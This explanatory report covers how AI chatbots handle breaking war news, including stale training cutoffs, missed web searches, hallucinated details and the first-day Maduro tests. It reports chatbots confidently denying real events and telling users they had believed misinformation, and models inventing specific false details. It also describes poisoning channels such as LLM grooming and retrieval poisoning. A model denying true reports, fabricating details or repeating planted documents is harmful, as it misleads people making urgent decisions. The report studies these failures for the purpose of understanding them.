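# Stale Knowledge, Fog of War and Poisoned Information in AI Systems Used During Live Crises

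## How AI systems learn about a crisis under way

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learns patterns from a large collection of text and then generates text to answer questions. Its training ends on some date, and the developer usually releases it months later. People, including soldiers and intelligence analysts, still ask these models about wars, coups and air strikes that are under way. Information about the last few hours has to come from a source other than training. The information available that early is sparse and contradictory, and some of it comes from people trying to mislead others.

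A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing or almost nothing. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up. If a war starts after the cutoff, parametric knowledge may cover the geography, the armies and the history of the dispute, but not the war itself.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so the next question about the same war needs a new search. Searches take time and cost money, and many chatbots do not run one for every question. Search routing is the automatic choice between searching and answering from memory. A model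 that answers without the relevant knowledge often produces fluent, specific and false details, such as a casualty figure nobody announced. This is called confabulation or, more commonly, hallucination.

Looking things up can correct stale knowledge, but it can't remove the uncertainty of war itself. The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz wrote in *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, that a fog of uncertainty covers three quarters of what action in war depends on. Later writers used the phrase "the fog of war" for the uncertainty of those who must judge a conflict from partial, late and contradictory reports. It extends to the enemy's strength and intentions, and often to the state of one's own forces. If nobody outside a general staff knows what a missile struck, a search can't find out, and the right answer is that the public does not know yet.

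### From the event to the decision

Suppose people in a capital city hear explosions at ten past two in the morning. Air defences have destroyed most of the incoming missiles above the city, but one has struck a fuel depot twenty kilometres outside it. Forty minutes later, someone abroad asks a chatbot, "Has the capital been hit?"

The event itself leaves the question without a clear answer. Debris has fallen on roofs inside the city limits, and the depot lies outside them. Whether either counts as a hit depends on who is asking and why. Nobody knows everything that happened. The air force knows what it fired at, the depot's staff know what burned, and residents know what they heard.

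The first reports of a crisis are fragmentary. For example, a news agency correctly reports that residents have heard explosions. Another outlet shortens this to "capital struck" and, in a hurry, adds a video filmed in a different city last year. Neither outlet is lying. Four more sites then copy the shortened headline, so one careless claim seems to have been confirmed five times. This is called circular reporting.

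A chatbot can't find these pages until a search engine has indexed them, which means that an automatic program visits each page, copies it and adds it to a searchable list. The program may visit a large news site within minutes and a small one much later. The search results can therefore include "capital struck" but omit the local paper whose reporter is at the depot, and a correction can lag behind the mistake it corrects. The problem is worst in a data void, a subject on which few reliable documents exist, such as a village that nobody wrote about before the crisis, because whatever anyone publishes on it fills the search results.

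The next step, routing, determines whether the chatbot searches the web. The question gives no date or country, and a student writing about 1940 could type nearly the same words. If the chatbot does not search, the model answers from parametric knowledge, in which the capital is at peace, and may well answer with an unqualified no. A chatbot denied the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in this way in January 2026. If the chatbot does search, retrieval turns the question into a query and returns a handful of web pages, the only ones used in the answer. Pages about a strike on the same city last year match the query about as well as pages about tonight's strike, and the retrieved copy of a live blog may be half an hour old.

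The model now has to combine pages that disagree into one paragraph. Many errors in this step, called synthesis, come from compression. The model may drop an attribution such as "residents say," merge the explosions over the city and the fire at the depot into a single strike, or attach the death toll of the older attack to the new one. The user's wording can also cause errors. If someone asks how many people died when the missile hit parliament, and no missile did, the model may answer without correcting the false premise.

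Readers get a short, fluent text, usually with links beside it. In a survey of 27 countries and territories, reported in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. By their own account, then, fewer than half of those who use chatbots for news regularly click through. Those who do are more likely than users of search engines or social media to be verifying the news or finding out about its source. A screenshot of an answer can also still be circulating hours later, when the reports behind it have changed.

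Finally, someone acts on the chatbot's answer. The person asking may be deciding whether to tell relatives to leave the city, or may be an analyst with two lines to fill in a commander's morning briefing. The briefing adds a risk because two lines leave little room to say that a claim is unconfirmed, and if another office quotes them, the chatbot's answer comes back looking like an official report.

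Everything so far can go wrong with nobody meaning any harm. An adversary has ways in as well, mostly through the material that flows into the system:

- At the event, an army can set out decoys for satellites and drones to photograph. Military measures meant to make an opponent's AI misjudge what it observes go by the name counter-AI.
- Among the first reports, a government or its sympathisers can release a fabricated video or a false communiqué.
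- In the search index, a propagandist can publish the same story across hundreds of sites that hardly any human reads, for language models to absorb or cite. Researchers call this LLM grooming.
- At retrieval, an attacker can plant a document so that a model will fetch it and repeat its claim, which is retrieval poisoning.

Error and deception need different remedies. Honest mistakes tend to differ from one another, and most fade as reporters reach the scene, so waiting an hour and reading more sources helps a good deal. A deceiver can make many apparent sources repeat the same false claim, and can change tactics when a filter catches the first attempt, so reading more sources may make the answer worse. In the text a model receives, a planted falsehood can look the same as an honest mistake. Deception is also easiest in the first hour and in data voids, where honest mistakes are already common,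 because there is little true material to compete with the false story.

### Who relies on these systems

Estimates of how many people use AI for news depend heavily on what a survey asks. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% of respondents in 2025 to 10% in 2026, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked about the past month, and 21% of UK adults said they had used AI for news, according to Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*.

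Very few Americans turn to a chatbot first for breaking news. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% said they look first to a chatbot, compared with 36% for a news organisation they prefer, 28% for a search engine and 19% for social media. More than a year later, despite rapid AI progress, Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026) also found that 1% used chatbots as their main source for the results of the November elections, compared with 29% for television.

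For now, surveys suggest that people use chatbots to ask about news they have already heard, rather than to learn about a war in the first place. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that in October 2026, 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the elections, and 71% of that group used them to check the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere. Among people who use chatbots for news, the Reuters Institute found that 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news and 33% ask how reliable a source is. People may behave differently under bombardment than during an election campaign, but if the habit carries over, chatbots will mostly serve in wartime as a check on rumours, which is about the hardest task they could have in the first hours. Chatbot users are also fairly trusting, with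 44% trusting news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

AI-written text reaches many people who never open a chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that an average of 20% of respondents across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week. Many more people use search engines than chatbots for breaking news. Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above some of its search results, but it withholds them for certain queries about breaking or developing news and shows links to original reporting instead. When the Reuters Institute compared British searches about the Iran war, queries about the latest news produced no AI Overview, but more contextual queries could produce one. The precaution is sensible but incomplete, because background information about a war can go out of date within hours.

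Military use is growing much faster, and on orders. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the secretary, Pete Hegseth, directs the US armed forces to become "AI-first". The Department of War is the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Decision-support software gathers, summarises or ranks information for someone who must decide, and the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also writes that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what its users intend.

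The memorandum rules out working with models that are months or years old and requires the newest ones to be available to the forces within 30 days of public release. This gives limited help with current events, because a model's knowledge usually ends some months before its release. Even with perfect compliance, a military user still needs retrieval for information about this week's war.

Another of the seven projects is GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give all three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and Fortune (2026) reported the addition of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. The Department of War counted more than 1.6 million users in the first six months. On 22 September, a senior official said that 1.7 million people had used the portal at least once, about half a million of them on nearly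 every working day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Before the portal opened, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI.

A day later, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, gave a higher figure. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports it as up to two million users a week, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports it as more than two million. A weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the system. The 1.7 million figure may have been out of date, since Fortune had already reported it three weeks earlier, but it is the safer of the two.

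These totals are a poor measure of how many people use AI to follow a war. Harper describes the portal as a tool for back-office functions and other tasks, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* mentions memos, slides and award packages. Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and sensor data for commanders, is closer to combat. Harper reports that it has more than 100,000 users.

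GenAI.mil is still exposed to every problem in the chain above. At its launch, the Department of War said that Gemini on the portal used retrieval-augmented generation and grounded its answers in Google Search, which made outputs reliable and dramatically reduced the risk of hallucination. BGR reports that some service members worried instead that stored Google results could corrupt the answers. Both have a point, because search replaces a model's outdated knowledge with whatever is on the web at that moment. That greatly improves answers on a quiet day but helps less during an air raid.

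Harper writes that the department also plans to put frontier models, the most capable ones available, on its secret and top-secret networks. A propagandist would have a harder time using a website to influence a model on a network with no connection to the public internet. But the model could retrieve only what someone had already brought onto that network, including any mistakes.

### Three crises

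Most of the evidence on how AI systems handle live crises comes from three recent ones. On the first day of each crisis, no model in use could have learned about it in training.

- 13 to 24 June 2025: Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day war. It began with Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear and military sites, and Iran responded with missiles and drones. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.
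- 3 January 2026: US forces struck targets in and around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to the United States.
- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel began a war with Iran, opening with air strikes, and Iran fired missiles and drones in return.

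## What a model takes the present date and state of the world to be

It is hard to tell how far out of date each model was when the three crises began, because developers usually publish a single knowledge cutoff, such as January 2025. Models know less and less about events in the months, and sometimes years, leading up to that date.

The main reason is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. An air strike produces a burst of news reports in its first week, then investigations, encyclopedia articles, lawsuits and memoirs for years. A developer who collects web pages a month after the strike gets only the early reports. Models retain facts better when many documents repeat them, so they retain less about events from the last few months before a cutoff. New collections of web pages also contain a lot of old text. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) cites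 earlier research that attributes gaps between official and effective cutoffs to this old text and to duplicates that developers failed to remove.

### Stated and measured cutoffs

Pęzik and colleagues built a test to find when a model's knowledge of the news ends. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story and used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions. They then picked 1,713 of these by hand, about seven for each week, keeping questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke. The model that drafted the questions also graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 against a reference answer, and its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators.

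A statistical procedure called changepoint detection then divides each model's scores, in date order, into stretches with different averages. Each extra division adds a penalty, so the procedure reports a break only where the change is too large to be noise. The dates it finds often differ from the official ones:

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Measured drops in accuracy |
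|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a chatbot for its cutoff is a poor way to find out. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, gives a date two years before its measured cutoff, which is ten months before the official one.

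The drop is often gradual. On the leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 with a stated cutoff of August 2025, scores 1.5 out of 2 on events of December 2024, 1.09 on January 2025, 0.62 on February, 0.21 on March and 0 on June. Software that skipped the web search for any event before the stated cutoff would therefore have sent questions about the twelve-day war of June 2025 to a model with almost no knowledge of that month. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly a year out of date when it was released, also in November 2025. Its score falls faster, from 1.57 on November 2024 to 0.63 on December and 0.14 on January 2025, the model's stated cutoff.

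These scores may understate what the models know. The test's instructions are to answer "I don't know" rather than speculate, and developers train some models to decline questions about recent events. But for someone asking about a war, it makes little difference whether a model lacks a fact or doesn't give it.

A model's release date is a bad guide to its training cutoff, even though newer models have later cutoffs. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)*, a compilation on a personal website, reports that a model released in June 2026 can have a cutoff of January 2025. It also reports that Anthropic publishes two dates, one for the period its models know best and one for the wider range of their training data. Most other developers publish only one date.

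Training also happens in stages, and each can have its own end date. After the first and largest stage, developers may continue with a smaller, newer collection of text and then train the model on example conversations. Claude Sonnet 4's average score falls from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an initial round of training ended in early 2023 and a smaller update followed. That may be right for one model, but models from nine companies show a drop in February 2023, and it is unlikely that all nine ended a training stage in the same month. A common source of web text, or harder questions from that month on, would better explain the shared drop. A model's knowledge can also run slightly past its stated cutoff date, as Grok-3's does, which complicates tests of whether models can forecast.

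### The year a model states and the year it implies

A model's knowledge of past events is different from its sense of when "now" is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) measured that sense in two ways. One was to ask for the current year in ten differently worded prompts and average the answers.

The other never mentions the present. The researchers give the model an opening such as "In 1960 there" or "In 2035 there" and look at the probabilities of the next word. If "was" and "were" are together more likely than "is", "are" and "will", the model treats that year as past. The implied current year is the earliest one for which this is no longer so:

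$$y^{*} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

Across 13 base models, which have only been trained to predict text, the implied year differed from the real cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. An older method, based on which dated texts a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. The tense test also gives better evidence about training stages than the February 2023 drop. In two versions of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, the implied year rose from 2021 and 2022 to 2023 and 2024 when training moved to a second, smaller collection of text.

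The year OLMo 2 states comes instead from the example conversations it was trained on. Before that training, its answers to the ten prompts varied widely, and in one version they averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards all ten answers were 2023, the most common year in the conversations. When the researchers shifted every year in the conversations by 200, the stated year also moved by 200.

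They then tried to change the stated and implied years together by completing the instruction "The current year is" with each year from 1900 to 2250. In a small OLMo 2 model trained to expect such an instruction, the stated year was right 94.6% of the time, but the implied year was right only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Some newer models did better. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of them, and Qwen3.5-9B both always stated the right year, but the 27B model implied it in 53.3% of cases and the 9B model in only 1.1%. Further training on shifted dates moved the implied year only when the target was fairly close. Direct edits to the weights could change either year, but not both at once.

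The 1.7% figure exaggerates the practical problem. Someone following a war needs a model to shift its assumed date by a year or two, which is a much smaller change than behaving as if it were 1905 or 2223. When the target was 2029, the small OLMo 2 model's verb tenses matched it. Using the right verb tense is also very different from knowing who governs Venezuela. Still, a model can evidently repeat today's date correctly while its other wording assumes an earlier one.

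### Putting today's date in the prompt

Many developers put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. This helps the model interpret words like "yesterday" and work out that its training is old, but it doesn't supply the events since then. The model can also misjudge the gap between its training cutoff and the current date, because models are bad at reporting their own cutoffs. In January 2026, GPT-OSS-120B's stated cutoff would have implied a gap of more than four years, when the measured gap was a little over two.

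*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), which tests facts rather than verb tenses, also finds that models often fail to apply the present date. It uses thousands of addresses whose correct province changed on 1 July 2025, when Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. At least 20 of the 67 models tested knew about the reform, but 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers when asked about old addresses without a date. When the question included a date, the figure rose to as much as 100%.

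A model's answer can depend on where the prompt gives the date. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt and switched off step-by-step reasoning. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of their answers. Most models made fewer of these errors when the date was in the question instead, and when reasoning was also switched on, seven of eight models made none. The researchers planned this comparison after seeing their earlier results and ran each question only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

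Someone asking about a war can write "as of 3 January 2026" in the question, which takes almost no effort and probably works better than relying on a chatbot's hidden instructions. But a date can only bring out knowledge the model already has, so on the day of Maduro's capture it could at most have prompted a search.

A model can still rely on outdated information after a search. When Phan and Nguyen supplied old and new passages side by side, small models that had never learned of the reform gave outdated answers 14 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 5% for five models that knew about it. Those five also differed in size or developer, so knowledge may not account for the whole difference. On the first day of a war, no model has learned about it in training. Phan and Nguyen also cite a study in which AI search agents had the current time in their instructions but came to treat the dates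 of the old pages they retrieved as the present.

### Accurate reports taken for fiction

A model can also have an accurate report in its input and still call the event fictional, satirical or part of a simulation. The chatbot that denied Maduro's capture made a simpler error, because it had not searched. Much of the evidence for this disbelief of accurate reports is anecdotal. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 accounts by the programmers Simon Willison and Andrej Karpathy of models that refused requests because they had the date wrong. Such accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is, since people are more likely to post odd conversations than ordinary ones.

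Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring it in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's list of current events in 2024 and 2025, all later than the training cutoffs of the seven models they tested. They kept only claims the models had judged wrongly from memory, then supplied accurate evidence from Wikipedia's references and asked for a new verdict. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, still got 75% of these claims wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74%. GPT-4o-mini got 44% wrong, DeepSeek-V3 43%, Qwen3-32B 11% and Llama 3 8B 3%.

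The test leaves out every claim that a model got right unaided, so these rates don't apply to news in general. The models could answer only true or false, so "false" might have meant that the evidence seemed insufficient, not that the story seemed invented. All seven models are now old. Even so, the rates range from 3% to 75%, which means that the choice of model matters a great deal.

Choosing Llama 3 8B on this basis would be a mistake, because a model that accepts almost any document will do very well on true news but will also repeat a planted story. In another part of the study, Sun and colleagues gave models doctored evidence that contradicted their correct verdicts. Llama 3 8B kept the correct verdict at most about a third of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 kept it 72% of the time when its earlier verdicts had been consistent.

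*CAAFC* (2026) tested a fact-checking system built on Llama 3.3 70B on 196 claims published on or after the model's release date and compared the results with those for older claims. It reached the more reassuring conclusion that the system relied mainly on retrieved evidence and that the model's internal knowledge had no significant influence. But the breakdown of results lists only eight true claims, far too few to show whether the system disbelieves real events.

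### Why a model might reject true news

A model may reject a report because the event is so surprising. Armies seldom fly a foreign president out of his own capital, so a model trained on decades of text will give such an event a low probability, and some doubt is reasonable. Suppose the chance of such an event in a given week is 1 in 10,000, and a report of it is 100 times as likely to appear if it happened as if it did not. One report raises the probability to about 1%, a second independent report to about 50%, and a third to 99%. Three copies of the same report should leave it at about 1%. A model with an old cutoff also starts from a lower probability than a person who follows the news, because it has missed the months of escalation.

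*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) gives this explanation some support. In its experiments, language models did not reliably distinguish improbable events from impossible ones, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. But the experiments did not involve weighing news reports. Surprise also can't easily explain the results of Sun and colleagues, since Wikipedia's list contains many routine elections and accidents, and models with presumably similar expectations had very different error rates.

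Developers also train models not to go along with false claims, and a model may learn that lesson too broadly. Sun and colleagues found that when models were consistently right without any evidence, they were mostly rejecting false claims. Such rejections made up 86% of these cases for Mistral-7B and over 59% for the others. This fits a general tendency to answer "false", though the percentages depend on how many false claims the test contained. The test of recent events can't settle the question either, because all its claims were true, and a model that answers "false" to anything unfamiliar would get the same results as one that disbelieves new events. A general reluctance to discuss recent news doesn't explain much of the difference between models. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash decline similar shares of questions about events after their measured cutoffs (96% and 99%, according to Pęzik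 and colleagues), yet Gemini got far more of the true claims wrong.

A third possibility is that models have seen so many invented companies, dates and emergencies in training and testing that they treat real ones as exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that was wrongly told it was in a simulation and took the 2026 date as proof. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that separate copies of the model, given each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. This suggests that the preceding context biased the model's reading, but Anthropic found no single root cause.

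The false instruction makes this a weak test of habituation, since a model with no such habit might have accepted the instruction too. The detail about the date seems more informative. If a model's implied year is 2024, it may treat a genuine date in 2026 as a sign of fiction, and its disbelief would then result partly from the stale sense of "now" that the verb-tense test detects. A fairly easy way to check would be to give models the same true reports with and without today's date in the question.

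Whatever the cause, software can try to decide when a model should trust its memory and when it should trust the evidence. Sun and colleagues propose comparing how stable the model's judgments are. Their method asks several times for the probability $p$ that a claim is true, first from memory and then with the evidence, and computes for each set

$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar{p}) - \overline{H(p)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the bars denote averages over the repeated runs. The result is zero if every run gives the same probability and grows as the runs diverge. The software uses the answer from memory only if its value is lower than the value with evidence by a margin of about 0.06 to 0.08, and otherwise follows the evidence.

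With five runs per claim, accuracy averaged over correct and incorrect evidence was between 57% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Stability across runs is an especially unreliable sign that a model is right about a new war, because a model whose training ended before the war began may deny it in all five runs.

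## Answering from memory: missed searches and invented details

On the morning of 3 January 2026, the magazine Wired asked four AI services about the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Two described it accurately, and the other two replied that it had never happened.

### Four answers to one question

American helicopters flew over Caracas at about 2 am local time, and President Donald Trump announced Nicolás Maduro's capture on social media a few hours later. Wired ran its test a little before 9 am in New York, nearly eight hours after the raid began, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Wired used the free, default version of each service because that is the one most people use, and asked, "Why did the U.S. invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?"

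Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), a Polish newspaper's account of the test, gives the models behind the answers and their stated cutoffs:

| Service | Stated cutoff | Answer | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | September 2024 | Denied the capture | Apparently none |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | January 2025, with some data up to July 2025 | Confirmed it | Yes |
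| Gemini (Gemini 3) | January 2025 | Confirmed it, citing 15 sources | Yes |
| Perplexity (model unknown) | Unknown | Denied the capture | Unclear |

Gemini added the American accusations of "narcoterrorism", the earlier military build-up and the Venezuelan government's view that the United States wanted its oil and minerals. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's belief to a mix-up, perhaps caused by sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, replied that no credible reporting supported the question and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

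### Old training data or a missed search

Wired treated the two denials as expected behaviour for models with old training data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives a similar explanation in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, arguing that pure language models have no information from after their training and that everything developers add on top varies in reliability.

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), they report asking ChatGPT Wired's question again on 5 January. This time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that the fault on 3 January was in search routing.

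The evidence favours the Tow Center, and the comparison between services on the first morning supports it more strongly than the Center's retest does. No model in the test could have known about the raid from training, and Claude and Gemini got it right because they searched. An old cutoff explains why a chatbot needs to search for such an event, but not why one chatbot searched and another didn't.

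The retest is less conclusive, because by 5 January there were far more articles to find and OpenAI could have corrected the answer by hand. Marcus suspects that it did, because ChatGPT answered him correctly a couple of hours after Wired's test. Slashdot readers also reported correct answers that afternoon. But nobody retrains a large model in two hours, so any such correction must have changed the instructions, the routing or some other part of the service around the model, and would not support the cutoff explanation.

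A journalist's test on 5 January also points to routing. In Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026), the journalist asked ChatGPT whether Trump had captured Maduro, and it drew on news articles but treated them as speculative. When the journalist asked whether the action was legal, ChatGPT called the event fictitious and said that Trump was not the sitting president. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT answered the Tow Center correctly that same day. One would expect such variation if software decides for each question whether to search. The hedged first answer must have another cause, since ChatGPT had already drawn on the news reports, and it looks more like the disbelief of accurate evidence that Sun and colleagues measured.

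A Perplexity spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that the system spent less computing power on the question and may have answered from stale data. If so, this was also a routing error, but one caused by an abuse filter. Perplexity may even have run a search. "Late 2025" is later than the stated cutoff of any other model in the test, so the phrase could have come from web pages written just before the raid.

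Chatbots had made this kind of mistake before. In July 2024, five hours after a gunman shot at Trump at a Pennsylvania rally, ChatGPT described reports of an assassination attempt as misinformation. Some other chatbots, such as Microsoft Copilot, did better with breaking news, according to Futurism's summary of tests by the Washington Post.

The two sides also disagree about who is responsible. Wired advised users to remember that chatbots are likely to be stuck in the past. The Tow Center replies that users can't see or control the routing, and that a company advertising live search has sold a defective product if the search doesn't run on a plain question about current events. This seems right, and Marcus's point about "pure" language models doesn't really answer it, because none of the four services is sold as one. The wording of the denials made things worse, because many people use chatbots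 to check rumours, and ChatGPT and Perplexity told someone with accurate information that they had probably fallen for misinformation.

### How a router chooses

AI companies don't disclose how their consumer chatbots route questions, but Google has documented one method for developers who build on Gemini. It is called dynamic retrieval. The system gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 for how much an up-to-date search would help, and runs the search if the score reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 0.3. Google's examples include:

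- "Write a poem about peonies": 0.13
- "Suggest a toy for a 2yo child": 0.36
- A request for a guacamole recipe: 0.55
- "Who won the latest F1 grand prix?": 0.97

Google says the model doesn't need to search for the toy prompt, yet its score of 0.36 is above the default threshold, so the default setting favours searching. A developer can set the threshold to 0 so that every prompt triggers a search, but Google warned when it announced the feature that needless searches add cost and delay. A Google Cloud reference page updated in March 2026 still describes the score and the threshold. ChatGPT's router may work quite differently.

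Wired's question is hard for a router to classify by wording alone. It has no clue like the word "latest" in the grand prix question. If Panama and Manuel Noriega replaced Venezuela and Maduro, it would be a question about the American invasion of 1989, which a model can answer well from memory. To handle the Venezuelan version, the software has to detect that the event is missing from the model's memory and search for it.

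The user can also be wrong about an event the model has no record of. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked several popular chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia, not Ukraine, had shelled it in June 2026, and every chatbot pointed out the false premise. ChatGPT also rejected the premise of Wired's question, but that premise was true. A model trained before both events can't tell from memory which premise is false, because it has no record of either attack. So training a chatbot to challenge false premises will make it deny more real news unless it is also made to search first.

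*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) shows that Anthropic told Opus 4.7 to use a tool, such as search, when the tool could supply missing information. The prompt for Opus 4.6 included a sentence stating that Trump was the current president, because the model would otherwise deny it. A developer could hardly add such a sentence for every air strike. Outsiders also can't check most of the instructions that matter here. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one prompt for each current model, which is used in some chats with search off, and does not publish the prompts used with search on.

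An AI system that has a search tool may not use it. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* states that search is enabled by default for all models, but its *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may" search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Users can force a search by choosing Search from the tools menu, or regenerate an existing answer with web results. Either is worth doing when an answer about this morning's events has no links beside it.

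The router may also depend on the user's language. *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web* (2026), an anonymous post on The AI Downside blog, describes a Reddit user who asked Gemini for the weather in English and got a search, then asked in Finnish and got none, every time. This is weak evidence, and Google has not explained the behavior, but it deserves a proper test because the people closest to a war often don't ask about it in English.

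The effect of missed searches on a chatbot's overall error rate is easy to calculate. If $s$ is the share of questions for which the chatbot searches, then

$$\text{error} = (1-s)\times \text{error from memory} + s\times \text{error with search}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot searches for 80% of questions and gets 7% of those wrong, and that it answers the rest from memory and gets 44% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.2 × 44% + 0.8 × 7% = 8.8% + 5.6% = 14.4%, and about 60% of the errors come from the questions answered from memory. With these numbers, searching for 95% of questions would reduce errors more than halving the error rate of searched answers. The first change would lower the overall rate to about 8.9%, and the second would lower it to 11.6%.

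The error rate from memory depends on which questions the router leaves unsearched. On an ordinary day these may be mostly about recipes and history, and answers from memory will usually be right. During the first hours of a war, some will be about the war. If 95% of the unsearched answers were wrong, the total error rate would rise to 24.6%, even if the router searched just as often and as well. A chatbot's average accuracy over a year is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the morning of an attack.

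### Why models fill gaps with detail

ChatGPT's denial contained two kinds of error. "Maduro is still in power" had been true when the model's training data ended, but the mix-up that supposedly explained the user's question was invented. The theoretical paper *Innovation* (2026) uses a framework in which a fact is any statement that the training documents could contain, whether or not it is true. By that definition, a model trained in 2024 would be hallucinating if it correctly stated that US forces had captured Maduro. The definition is useful for proofs, but a model that doesn't hallucinate in this sense can still be wrong about current events.

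Invented details are easier to spot when they are more specific. During the war with Iran, people were sharing a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. When the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked ChatGPT about the video, it attributed it to an Israeli news outlet and gave a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv, all of which were wrong.

The best-known account of why models invent details is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which has one part for each main stage of training. In the first stage, a model learns to produce text like its training data. It can learn things that follow patterns, such as spelling, but some facts are arbitrary. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model that has seen the date only once, or never, has little basis for an answer. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three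 times for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates.

They relate the problem to a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. If a model misjudges some share of the statements in a test that is half valid statements and half random errors, its error rate when writing its own statements will be roughly at least twice that share. For arbitrary facts, they give a more concrete bound. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

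Casualty counts, the names of dead commanders and the minute of an explosion are arbitrary in the same way. If the attack came after the cutoff, the training data contain none of these details. But the data do contain thousands of reports of earlier attacks, which usually include a death toll, a hospital and an official spokesman. The model has learned this pattern, so it can write a convincing report of the new attack by inventing the details.

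Kalai and colleagues prove their bound for well-calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often they are right. The bound doesn't apply to a model that answers "I don't know". The second stage of training could teach models to give that answer, but the researchers argue that it often teaches them to guess instead, because developers want high scores on tests that count only correct answers. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

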